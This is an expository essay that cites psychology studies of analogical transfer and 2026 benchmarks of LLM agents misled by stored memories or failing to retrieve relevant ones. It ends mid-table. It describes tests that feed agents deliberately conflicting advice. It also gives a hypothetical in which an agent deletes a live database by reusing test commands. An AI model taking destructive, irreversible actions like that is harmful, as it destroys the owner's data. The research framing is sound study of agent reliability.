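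Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story that contains the same idea. A general wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. Small groups can pass safely over the mines on the roads, but a large force would set them off. The general therefore splits up his army and sends the groups down different roads to arrive together. The table shows how many students then thought of the converging rays:

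| What students had | Found the solution |
|---|---|
| **No story** | 8% of 50 |
| **The story in front of them, with a hint** | 76% of 47 |
| **The story memorised along with two others, with a hint** | 92% of 12 |
| **The story memorised along with two others, no hint** | 20% of 15 |

Most students without the hint never thought of using the story. Those given the hint learned from it only that a story might help them, not how. Forgetting can't explain the gap, because students who had memorised the stories remembered the general equally well with or without the hint. Difficulty with mapping (working out what in one situation corresponds to what in the other) can't explain it either, because nearly everyone managed it once they tried.

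Those two groups were small, but a further experiment supports the same conclusion. Of 17 students who had memorised only the general's story, 41% found the solution unprompted, and the total rose to 76% after a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* replicated the advantage of a hint. Transfer without a hint is less reliable. In a later experiment with a six-minute gap between the stories and the problem, it was weak when the context stayed the same and absent when the context changed.

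A hint helps a lot because people then know that a useful analogy exists and have only a few stories to search. An agent gets similar help if its software pastes the right lesson into the prompt. Noticing the analogy may still not be enough to solve the new problem. Novick and Holyoak (1991) gave students mathematical word problems and found that many who could map an old problem onto a new one still had trouble adapting the old method.

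Some students read a different story, in which the general splits up his army for a parade so that the whole country can see it. His solution sounds the same, but its purpose is no longer to concentrate force. With a hint, 49% of these students thought of the converging rays. They did worse than students who read about the attack, so the match between the problems matters. But many still borrowed a solution that had served a different purpose, and it happened to work for the tumour.

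The stories also narrowed people's thinking. Among students who read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the attack. A lesson that fits can still make an agent overlook other good solutions.

### How structure-mapping works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, from the early 1980s, gives a precise account of what people match when they draw an analogy. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, distinguish several parts of a situation:

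- **Objects**, such as the script and the customers' names.
- **Attributes** of a single object, such as being text.
- **First-order relations** between objects, such as the script destroying the names.
- **Higher-order relations** between relations, such as one event causing another.

An analogy pairs each object in the source case with one object in the target case so that the relations carry over, however different the objects are. The loss of the names looks like this:

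cause[destroys(script, names) and no-copy(names), lost(names)].

The photo job has destroys(upload, photos) and no-copy(photos). If the agent matches the script to the upload and the names to the photos, everything inside the brackets has a counterpart in the photo job except the loss. The agent can then predict the missing part, lost(photos). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this step inference projection.

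Two situations usually match in many ways, so people need a way to choose which matches matter. According to the theory, they prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one, over isolated matches. If both jobs ran on a Tuesday, that match is isolated because nothing else in either story depends on the day.

The theory compares descriptions, however, so it can help an agent use a diagnosis but not check whether the diagnosis is right.

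### What brings an old story to mind

Gentner and colleagues suspected that people use one kind of similarity to remember a case and another to judge it. In one experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new stories, each designed to resemble one of the earlier ones, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Other students rated how sound each match was, meaning how well they could predict one story from the other.

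In one of the old stories, a hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The new stories came in four kinds. The table describes the versions written for Karla, with averages over all the stories:

| New story | Shares | Reminded people of the old story | Soundness, from 1 to 5 |
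|---|---|---|---|
| **A sportsman shoots at an eagle and misses. She gives him feathers, and he promises peace.** | Objects and causes | 56% | 4.41 |
| **A country's missiles miss its neighbour, which sells it computers. It promises peace.** | Causes only | 12% | 4.16 |
| **An eagle gives a sportsman feathers for a promise of peace. He later shoots her with them.** | Objects only | 53% | 2.70 |
| **A country sells its neighbour computers for a promise of peace. They later guide the missiles that hit it.** | Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

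All four kinds of story share some individual events with the old story, such as an attack and a gift. Whether a story also shared the causes had almost no effect on whether people remembered the old story, but it accounted for nearly all of the difference in how sound people thought the match was. People mostly failed to recall the old stories that they would have considered sound matches.

Overall similarity doesn't explain the result either, because students rated the stories about countries, which shared only causes with the originals, as *more* similar to them than the stories that shared only objects. People had also taken in the causes when they first read the stories, since in another experiment they could use the causal structure to choose between possible matches.

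This is evidence against the idea that people file memories under goals and causes, as Schank thought and as Hammond's program CHEF does. Filing them that way may still work well in a machine. Causes also have some use in human memory. In an earlier experiment with MIT students, 44% of the stories that shared causes but not objects with an old story reminded the students of it, against 25% of those that shared neither. The psychologists Holyoak and Koh varied the story that came before the tumour problem and found that objects and causes affected spontaneous recall about equally, though only causes affected whether people could apply the story. People solving a problem may discard useless memories before they mention them, which could make causes look more important for recall than they are.

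Gentner and colleagues modelled their results with a program called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". It first quickly compares which objects and relations two descriptions contain, without checking how they fit together. It then runs the slower structure-mapping process on the few best candidates. A useful case that looks different may be missed by the quick comparison. Searching by embedding has the same weakness.

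### Analogies outside the laboratory

People seem to do better when they can choose their own analogies. The psychologists Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked people to invent analogies for an argument about Canada's budget deficit, and most drew on subjects far from politics and economics. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, likewise report that the analogies people produce for political arguments typically rest on structural similarities, especially causal ones. Dunbar also sat in on molecular biologists' meetings and heard many analogies, but nearly all compared one biological system with another.

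People probably do understand their own experiences better than a story they read once for an experiment. But these studies count only the analogies people found. Gick and Holyoak could count the misses because they knew which story their students should have used, but nobody knows how many useful comparisons the biologists overlooked. People arguing about a deficit can also make up a comparison instead of remembering one.

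Trench and Minervino (2015) tried to close these gaps by using scenes from popular films as the old cases. Participants invented their own analogies for a new situation, and the experimenters checked whether a suitable film came to mind. Even though participants were free to choose their analogies, they recalled the film more often when the new situation resembled it on the surface.

### From a misleading memory to a wrong answer

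If surface similarity brings the wrong case to mind, people can still reject it. The ratings of the hawk stories suggest that they are good at this, but those stories are easy to understand, and the wrong case is harder to reject in technical problems. The psychologist Brian Ross (1984) taught students six principles of probability, each through a story, such as one about a drunk man and his keys. When a test problem had a familiar kind of story but required a different principle, students did worse than when the story was unfamiliar. This effect, in which past experience makes performance worse, is called negative transfer.

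Laura Novick (1988) gave mathematics problems to students with high and lower scores on a standard mathematics test. The students had already studied one problem that looked different from the new one but needed the same method, and another that looked similar but needed a different method. Both groups often tried the method from the similar-looking problem first. The high scorers abandoned it sooner, so their advantage came more from checking an analogy than from avoiding the wrong memory.

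People who lack the relevant knowledge can also misjudge which problems are analogous. Stephen Reed (1987) had students rate how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another. They sometimes preferred a problem with a similar story but the wrong structure to one with a different story but the right structure. Gentner and colleagues suggest that the students may have known too little to use an analogy that was hard to see.

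A false analogy can also contain part of a good idea. Gick and Holyoak asked some students to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of the 24 then proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21 students. This treatment would fail because rays, unlike soldiers, can't gather near their target, so repeated doses affect the tumour no more than they affect the healthy tissue. The students had to write down even ideas they rejected, so some may have seen the flaw.

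### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

Irrelevant details can influence political advice too. In an experiment from Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 42 political science students recommended how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. Some versions hinted at the Second World War, with refugees in railway boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others hinted at the Vietnam War, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war. Students who read the Second World War versions recommended a more forceful response.

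Two other experiments found a similar effect in people with professional experience. The participants, 14 sportswriters and 18 coaches, rated invented American football players higher when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional player. All these groups were small, and later work on explicit historical lessons found weaker effects.

Ghilani and colleagues had some people read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 led to the Second World War, and others read that appeasement at Munich in 1938 did. Participants then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory towards Iran over its nuclear programme, and predicted what Iran would do. If they applied the lesson, they should have been more pessimistic when the American policy matched the mistake they had read about.

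Among 132 Belgian students, average scores differed by about 12 points, on a scale from −100 to 100, depending on whether the policy matched. In a replication with 392 British participants, the averages were about the same. Across four studies, the effect was a tiny 0.08 standard deviations, though it was 0.24 among people who knew less about the current situation. A general warning about Munich may therefore have little influence on someone who already has a view of Iran.

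Governments have at least talked as though such lessons guided them. In July 1950, President Truman asked Congress to send troops to Korea and cited "the fateful lesson of the 1930's", that appeasement leads to war. *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines how President Johnson's advisers drew on the Korean War when they decided to fight in Vietnam fifteen years later. The comparison suggested to them that American force could stop communist aggression from the north, but that too much force might bring China into the war. Khong argues that this helps explain why Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and a heavier attack.

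George Ball, a senior State Department official, had pointed out important differences between the two wars. South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam's government was weak and much of the fighting was against insurgents. Johnson escalated anyway. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) quotes Khong as saying that decision makers tend to select analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities".

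But the analogies may have been only for show. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* points out that politicians also invoke lessons to sell policies they already want for other reasons. Khong's best answer is that Johnson's advisers used the same analogies in private, and that the Korean analogy helps explain which military option they chose as well as how they defended it. Historical records can't settle this as an experiment could, because nobody can rerun the 1965 decision with advisers who don't remember Korea.

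Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials to use history, proposed a simple discipline in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before deciding what to do, officials should:

1. Separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they merely presume.
2. Write down any past case that comes to mind, with its likenesses to the present and its differences.

Writing down differences makes it harder to follow the first analogy that comes to mind. Separating what is known from what is presumed could also help, for example when an agent has only presumed that it is working on a test database. But the procedure doesn't determine which entries matter, and people can read a good list of differences and discount it, as they did with Ball's. Neustadt and May support their advice with case histories, so it is hard to know how much the advice improves decisions.

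### Comparing two cases

Making people think harder about a single story doesn't seem to help much. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried asking students to summarise the general's story, telling them its principle, and adding a diagram, all with little success. When students read two analogous stories and described how they were alike, many worked out the common principle without being asked to. The better they described it, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem. Stating the principle and adding a diagram also helped once there were two stories.

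Comparing the stories helps because any detail that differs between them can't be essential to what they share. Similarly, if a second loss involved a settings file, the shop's agent would have a reason to leave databases out of its lesson.

Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson studied this with people learning to negotiate. They had participants read two cases that used the same strategy, such as a contract whose terms depend on a future event that the two sides disagree about. Some participants gave advice on each case separately, while others compared the cases. In a 1999 experiment, management students who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later face-to-face negotiation. Both groups had the same information, so remembering two cases isn't enough to make people use the strategy. In a meta-analysis of 57 experiments by Alfieri and colleagues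 (2013), comparison had an average benefit of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The benefit was larger when learners had to look for similarities and when they were given the principle afterwards.

Comparison can also help people remember cases they encountered before they knew the principle. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that people who compared two new examples were better at recalling an older one with the same structure. Someone facing a new problem could search memory more effectively by first thinking of a second problem like it. But Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people are still much less likely to transfer a lesson between different subjects without prompting when the cases look unlike each other.

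### What experts notice

Experts, who have compared many cases, group problems differently from novices. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics undergraduates and eight advanced doctoral students to sort textbook problems. The undergraduates tended to group spring problems together and inclined-plane problems together. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle that solved them, such as conservation of energy, even if one problem involved a spring and another an inclined plane.

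How people group things affects which lessons they transfer. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes experiments in which people arranged animals by how similar they seemed, and some grouped snakes with worms. The closer a person had placed an animal to the ladybug, the more likely they were to extend what they had learned about metamorphosis to the ladybug. A beginner who transfers the wrong lesson may therefore be reasoning sensibly but grouping things poorly.

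Chi and VanLehn (2012), in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, propose that experts use surface features too, by noticing how they interact. A beginner could read "this script deletes a column" and "the last backup failed" off a screen. An experienced engineer would see that together they mean the column's data could be lost for good. If this is right, people can learn to look for such combinations without having to find something hidden beneath the surface.

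Expertise also creates habits that can mislead. *Expertise as mental set* describes tasks on which experts do worse than novices. In one, people had to find one word that goes with "plate", "broken" and "shot". The answer is "glass", but people who knew a lot about baseball had more trouble finding it, because "plate" made them think of "home plate". They had trouble even when the experimenters warned them that their baseball knowledge would mislead them.

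## When do AI agents apply a lesson that does not fit?

AI agents can get stuck on a record of a similar task, much as people who knew a lot about baseball kept thinking of home plate even after a warning. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this tendency "experience following" in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. The more a new task resembles the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the old output.

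They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each started with a store of 100 or 180 past tasks and their solutions. Before each new task, the software retrieved between one and four similar records as examples. Xiong and colleagues varied what the agent added to the store as it worked, which had a large effect on its success rate:

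| What the agent added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| **Every finished task** | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| **Tasks that a language model judged successful** | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| **Tasks with a correct result** | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On health records and driving, an agent that stored everything did worse than one that stored nothing new.

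Similar outputs don't prove that an agent is copying, because similar tasks usually have similar right answers. Xiong and colleagues got stronger evidence from a further test with the driving agent. They kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own paths with correct ones, and the agent immediately did better. The gap between the two versions grew over time when the agent stored everything or let a language model judge what to store. A bad path in the store became an example for later drives, which produced more bad paths.

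Most of that damage came from wrong records, which do harm even where they fit, rather than from false analogy. But some records were correct and still unhelpful. The published version of the paper, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2026), warns that "seemingly correct executions" can mislead an agent. One result supports this. When an agent stored only tasks with a correct result, deleting the records that repeatedly preceded failures raised its success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Some of the deleted records may have contained flawed reasoning that led to the right answer, but others were probably sound solutions to their own tasks that didn't suit the new ones.

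### Lessons from other kinds of work

A store that covers many kinds of work gives an agent more chances to find something useful, and more chances to draw a false analogy. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tried this with six coding benchmarks, which ranged from short programming puzzles to repairs of real software and machine learning research. On each benchmark, the agent could use only memories from the other five. It ran on GPT-5-mini and saw three memories per task, in one of four formats. The table shows how many tasks it solved at least once in three attempts:

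| Format | What it keeps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | – | 52.3% |
| **Trajectory** | Every command and its output | 53.4% |
| **Workflow** | A goal and the actions that achieved it | 53.8% |
| **Summary** | A short account of the attempt and why it succeeded or failed | 54.6% |
| **Insight** | General advice, without file names or other details | 56.0% |

The best format, insights, raised the average by 3.7 percentage points, or about 18 more tasks out of 490. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points from insights. Kim and colleagues found that memories had helped mostly by supplying general habits, such as checking the required output format or testing a change before submitting it. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. This helps explain why insights did best, since a habit can carry over to another kind of programming even if the commands are different.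 On a benchmark of command-line tasks, insights raised success from 31.5% to 36.0%, while trajectories lowered it to 27.0%.

Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it. They found three kinds of harm:

- **Anchoring on a superficial likeness.** The agent took assumptions from a memory that sounded similar but came from a different kind of problem. In a related example, an agent working in C++ copied a way of writing files that belonged to the language R.
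- **False confidence in checks.** The agent ran a quick test of its own, as a memory advised, and took a pass as proof that it had finished. It had missed part of the official requirements.
- **Misapplied good practice.** The agent followed a routine that had worked elsewhere, even where it conflicted with what the new task asked for.

False confidence differs from the other two errors. Testing a change was good advice for the new task too, but the agent expected too much from its test.

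Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, looked more closely at why detailed records are risky. In the simulated household ALFWorld, their agent first practised tasks of the form "put X in Y" and then tasks of the form "put a clean X in Y". The requests sound almost the same, but a record of the easier task leaves out the cleaning. The table shows success on new cleaning tasks:

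| What the agent had practised | Full records | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleaning tasks only** | 80.5% | 65.5% |
| **Easier tasks, then cleaning tasks** | 71.0% | 72.0% |

Full records were much better when every record came from the right kind of task, but they lost that lead once the store also contained records of easier tasks. The agent still did better with them than without memory, when it solved only 54% of the cleaning tasks. Adding the easier tasks lowered success by 26.1 points on tasks that the agent couldn't solve without memory, but raised it by 4.6 points on tasks that it could. An agent seems to depend less on the records it retrieves when it already has a method that works.

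*STRATA* (2026) describes a more extreme case in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. An agent retrieved a procedure whose goal sounded similar to its own but was the opposite, and followed it word for word. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another on a type of task that an agent without memory solved. An agent can execute a detailed procedure directly, which makes the procedure useful but also dangerous when it doesn't fit.

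Advice can also mislead when it is too broad. For example, a note in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) recommends a heat source for tasks that involve changing a substance's state, but some of those tasks involve freezing.

### Two tests named MemTrapBench

In the summer of 2026, two groups independently released tests of misleading memories, both called MemTrapBench. One uses conversations, and the other uses tasks in a web browser.

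Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, built 1,050 conversations of 18 to 40 turns. Each establishes a pattern, adds some unrelated talk, and ends with a question to which the pattern doesn't apply. The question can be answered without the conversation, so a model with no memory has a fair chance. There are four types of trap:

- **Task boundary (350 items).** Earlier answers had to follow a strict template, but now the user just wants a battery voltage as a plain number.
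- **Cognitive bias (350).** Earlier puzzles asked the model to make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. The new numbers are 4, 1, 1 and 1, which require a factorial: 4! × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24.
- **Trauma (150).** A user berated the model for recommending epinephrine to a child with a rare condition that made it dangerous. Now a healthy child has a severe allergic reaction and needs the drug. (The name is only an analogy.)
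- **Safety (200).** The conversation gave a harmless meaning to "teratogenic", which really means causing birth defects. Now the user asks whether a teratogenic drug is reassuring.

Wang and colleagues compared five ways of supplying the conversation: the full text, and four memory systems that condense or search it. A language model graded each answer for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. These are the average scores out of 100:

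| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| **Full text** | 60.7 | 71.0 |
| **LightMem** | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| **MemOS** | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| **SimpleMem** | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| **EverMemOS** | 71.2 | 66.5 |

Every memory method lowered the average score by more than ten points. On a subset of the task boundary items, Gemini scored 92.3 with no memory and 31.1 with a conversation that contained the trap. It scored 94.4 with a similar conversation from which Wang and colleagues had removed the trap, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

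Wang and colleagues also wrote a version of the epinephrine conversation without the insults. Both versions made clear that the drug was unsafe only for the earlier patient, but the correctness score was 91.1 without the insults and 66.4 with them. The harsh feedback made the model apply the warning more widely. Writing "NEVER" in capital letters in an agent's own notes might have a similar effect, though this experiment tested only abuse from a user.

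Because every item is a trap, these scores don't indicate how often memory misleads a model in ordinary use.

The browser test comes from Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*. It has 231 tasks with a median length of 15 steps. At every step the agent sees a short passage of advice, which is helpful, conflicts with the task, or comes from a different task on the same website. The conflicting advice mentions real buttons and sounds plausible, but leads to the wrong result. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points:

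| Model | Success without memory | Helpful advice | Conflicting advice | Advice for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 10.8% | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| **Gemma-4-26B** | 12.1% | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 22.5% | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 32.9% | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

Advice for another task had almost no effect, so seeing a lesson that doesn't apply isn't enough to harm an agent's performance. Conflicting advice reduced success to 1.3% for three of the models and 6.9% for Gemini. Stronger agents suffer more damage, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but mainly because they have more successes to lose. Gemini lost a smaller share of its successes (about 79%) than the weaker models did (88% to 94%).

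A related experiment on 77 WebArena tasks shows how the harm develops. Five models followed the conflicting advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues then measured how often two of the models returned to the path they had taken without memory, once they had left it. The models returned in 27% to 42% of runs with helpful advice, but in only 7% to 15% with conflicting advice. For Qwen3.5-27B, conflicting advice also did more harm if it stayed in view than if it appeared only at the first step. In all 77 tasks, memory had already changed the result for at least one model, so the effects are probably larger than usual.

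The conflicting passages are also an unusually hard test, because people and a language model wrote them to be wrong for the task, so they resemble bad instructions more than lessons that were once sound. Chen and colleagues found much smaller effects when they gave two models automatically generated memories on 684 WebArena tasks. Success fell by 1.9 points for one model and rose by 1.7 for the other. When retrieval was limited to memories with a higher relevance score, both models did slightly worse than without memory.

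### A mismatch that did no visible harm

Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, distinguishes between mismatches of a memory and a task, errors, and errors that the memory caused. Suppose the shop's agent retrieves "back up before migrating" while working on the throwaway test database. That is a mismatch, whatever the agent does next. If the agent then misspells a table name, it has made an error, but it might well have made the same error without the lesson.

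*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. A language model compared the failed runs with successful ones and traced 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent had followed. It found no link to memory in the other 48%. The most common problem, a memory that was itself wrong, accounted for 20% of the failures, so sound memories applied outside their scope accounted for at most another 20%.

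Cao tested mismatches with a single small model, qwen3:8b, which has 8 billion parameters. The stored procedure was to find the cheapest valid product in each category and add up the prices. Cao wrote eight short shopping tasks, most of which departed from the procedure's assumptions. For example, the shopper might need several packs of each item, or a discount might apply to a particular pair. The model did each task once with the original procedure, once with a paraphrase, once with a version adapted to tables, and once with no memory, for a total of 32 runs.

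In one task, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers cost $4 each, so following the procedure costs $8. But another pair, at $6 each, comes with a $5 discount and costs $7. The model chose the $7 pair every time. Across the 32 runs, it never made the mistake that Cao had predicted from the mismatch.

This result is useful, but it is not strong evidence that mismatches are safe. At most 18 of the runs gave the model a stored procedure and a task designed to expose its misuse. Even if those runs were independent random trials, zero errors in 18 would be consistent with an error rate of about 15%. The tasks were also short, and each stated everything the model needed, including the discount.

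In an earlier pilot, the model had to buy four packs of almonds and three of rice crackers. Without memory, it found the cheapest total, $20.00. With either of two stored procedures, it answered $36.80 because it chose almonds at $7.40 instead of $3.20. Both procedures said to take the lowest price, so following them would have avoided the error. Eighteen further runs didn't reveal a recurring cause.

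### When a misfit becomes harmful

Cao's tasks stated all the evidence, but so did many of the questions that Wang and colleagues' models got wrong. Model strength can't explain the difference, because Cao's model was the smallest. A more likely explanation is that Cao's tasks explicitly stated the fact that made the old rule no longer apply, such as the discount. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out cues such as "ignore previous rules", so their models had to notice that the situation had changed. Wang and colleagues' conversations also repeated the old pattern, whereas Cao's model saw the procedure once. This repetition probably matters less, since a quarter of the conversation was enough to cause most of the damage.

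A lesson that does not fit is also more dangerous when the agent can carry out the steps it suggests and those steps look like progress. Advice for another task on the same website did little harm, perhaps because it rarely suggested anything that seemed to serve the current goal. Chen and colleagues' conflicting advice did the most damage on tasks that offered a tempting wrong option alongside the right one. Three models that had solved between 24% and 36% of those tasks solved none when given the advice.

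A lesson that does not fit may do more harm on longer tasks, because the agent can take many more wrong steps after an early mistake. Conflicting advice had no consistent effect on tasks of about three steps, but it hurt all three models tested on tasks of about seven and 15 steps. Those tasks came from different benchmarks, so length may not be the only reason. Neither version of MemTrapBench covers the strongest current models, which may notice more of their mistakes.

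Most systems leave the agent to notice when a past lesson does not fit. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that they generally pass the selected experience to the agent without explicitly testing whether its assumptions still hold.

Suppose the shop's agent has stored the commands it uses to refresh the throwaway test database. They delete every table and run a script to rebuild them. The owner then asks the agent to "refresh" the live product database, meaning that it should update the prices. The request sounds familiar, the stored commands would run without an error, and she doesn't mention that no script can rebuild the live data. If the agent reuses the commands, it may delete the live data before it discovers the difference.

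## Why do AI agents fail to use a lesson that does fit?

The shop's agent can also lose data because its search doesn't retrieve a lesson that applies. When the owner asks it to replace the product photos, a search by wording may return notes about image sizes instead of "back up before migrating". The model sees only what the search returns. If it saw the backup lesson alongside the request, it might well realise that overwriting photos can destroy them, just as deleting a column destroyed the names.

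### An allergy and a macaron recipe

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this problem called InMind. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the assistant should warn the user, but neither message mentions almonds. One memory system recalled the allergy when asked about it directly, but answered the macaron request with a recipe that began with 110 grams of almond flour. In another task, the parent of a two-year-old asks how to make corn kernels taste good, and the assistant should warn that whole kernels are a choking risk.

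The researchers hid each fact in a history of 47 chat sessions, with 38 sessions after it. They asked one question that requested the fact directly and one that needed it indirectly. As a control, they gave the model just the fact and the indirect question. Without these checks, a wrong answer to the indirect question could mean that the system had lost the fact, that the search hadn't found it, or that the model didn't know what macarons contain.

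| | Direct question answered | Fact reached the model for the indirect question | Indirect question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini with the fact in view** | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| **Six memory systems** | 76.0–100% | 0.8–12.0% | 3.2–14.4% |
| **Plain embedding search, best version** | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| **Short file, always in view** | 98.4% | – | 68.8% |

Most of the failures came from the search, because the systems had stored the facts and the model usually used them correctly when it received them. Some scores are higher than the share of facts that reached the model, because it sometimes gave a general allergy warning without having the relevant fact.

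Better embeddings helped a little, since they capture some connections between topics from training. A-RAG, a system that could search up to 15 times per question, scored only 4.8% with one embedding model and 7.2% with another. Suppose a cat owner asks about lilies, many of which are poisonous to cats. Searching for "does the user keep a cat?" would help, but an agent will try that only if it already suspects that cats are the problem. Likewise, the shop's agent could find its lesson by searching for "data we lost because there was no copy", but only if it already suspected that the photos were at risk.

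InMind's designers started with 1,000 candidate tasks and removed 700 because the fact and the question were too similar. That left the cases similarity search handles worst, so the low scores don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations that wasn't filtered this way, *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) found that similarity search retrieved 66% of the evidence needed to answer, while a method that separates memories when they call for different decisions retrieved 83%.

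GPT-5-mini also graded its own answers in InMind. An expert checked 100 of its grades for indirect questions and found 15 too generous and none too harsh, so the memory systems may have done worse than the table shows. But the grading didn't penalise needless warnings, so an assistant that always gave a warning would score well.

### Showing the model everything, or checking everything

The file in the table's last row held at most 200 lines. A model rewrote it after every session, and the software put the whole file in the prompt before each question, so no search was needed. This closed most of the gap.

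This approach requires the model to update the file constantly, and as the history grows, facts displace one another. Every request also exposes the user's whole profile, including irrelevant medical details. An agent that stores lessons this way may also follow some that don't fit.

Someone also has to choose what goes in the file before knowing what will matter. MemoryOS, one of the six systems, already keeps a user profile in view, but it scored at most 14.4% because the profile rarely contained the needed fact.

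The alternative is to check every memory against each new question. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) did this with Jev, a model adapted from a language model to return a probability instead of text. For each InMind question, Jev estimated how likely each of 241 stored exchanges was to help answer it. Jev ranked the right exchange first in 84.8% of tasks, while a standard keyword search did so in 1.6%. With the top five exchanges in its prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 76.0% of the indirect questions correctly, close to the 84.0% it got when the researchers gave it the fact.

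Checking all 241 exchanges cost $0.00834 per question. At that rate, checking 100,000 exchanges would cost about $3.50 per question, and an agent may need to search many times during one job. Filtering the exchanges by similarity first would be cheaper, but it would discard the memories this method is meant to find.

The model that does the checking also has to separate useful memories from vaguely related ones. On 20 of the tasks, Jev and an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-9B, each placed the right exchange among their top 50 results 18 times, but Qwen3.5-9B ranked it first only 8 times, compared with 17 for Jev. The length of each record also matters. When Jev judged whole chat sessions instead of single exchanges, it ranked the right one first only 49.6% of the time, so a lesson is probably easier to find on its own than inside a long account of a job.

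InMind's memories are personal facts, not lessons from failure. Similarity search works the same way on both, so the basic problem carries over, but the percentages probably don't. Lessons may be easier to retrieve, because jobs at one shop tend to resemble one another more than allergies resemble recipes. Whoever writes a lesson can also name the danger in general terms, whereas a user who mentions an allergy can't list every food that contains nuts. But retrieving a lesson may help less, because the model still has to work out whether the reason behind it holds, while an allergy's importance is obvious next to the recipe.

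### Avoiding the same mistake twice

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use a lesson from one failure to avoid a similar one. They collected 1,821 records of agents attempting tasks in six settings, from household chores to group travel planning, and marked what went wrong in each. In the test, an agent learns from the record of one failure, then may go through several "noise" episodes without that kind of mistake. It then takes over another attempt just before an earlier agent made a similar mistake. The failure avoidance rate is the share of tests in which the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

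The failure it learned from can be at three distances from the test:

- **Same episode:** the agent takes over the attempt it has just studied.
- **Same subtask:** it takes over a different attempt at the same subtask.
- **Same task:** it takes over an attempt at a different subtask, such as another game in Jericho, a set of text adventures.

The table shows avoidance rates for the same episode on Jericho, with Qwen3-32B as the model. The average covers six methods of learning from experience, including Reflexion.

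| Noise episodes in between | None | Four | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| **Average of six learning methods** | 33.4% | 32.6% | 21.9% |
| **Plain similarity search** | 30.8% | 22.2% | 9.1% |
| **ReMem, which reorganises its memories** | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as episodes accumulate. This is plausible for similarity search, since each new record is another that the search could return instead of the useful one. But the rate also fell for the agent without memory, so the tests after nine episodes may simply have been harder. The learning methods' average lead over that agent did not decline steadily either. It was 10 points with no noise, less than 1 point with four episodes and 14 points with nine. There were also few tests, as 8.3% is probably one test in twelve.

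An agent can also fail to use a lesson because it no longer has it stored. In Huang (2026), *What Should an Agent Remember?*, a program received ten facts, kept the latest five and then had to find one of the ten. It failed on 319 of 600 questions, each time because it had dropped the fact. Such failures are expected when a program discards half of what it receives, but better search can't prevent them. Reflexion, which keeps only its latest one to three reflections, has the same weakness.

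BenchTrace's results for lessons from a different game are stranger. These are the Jericho figures with no noise episodes:

| | Avoided the old mistake | Game score |
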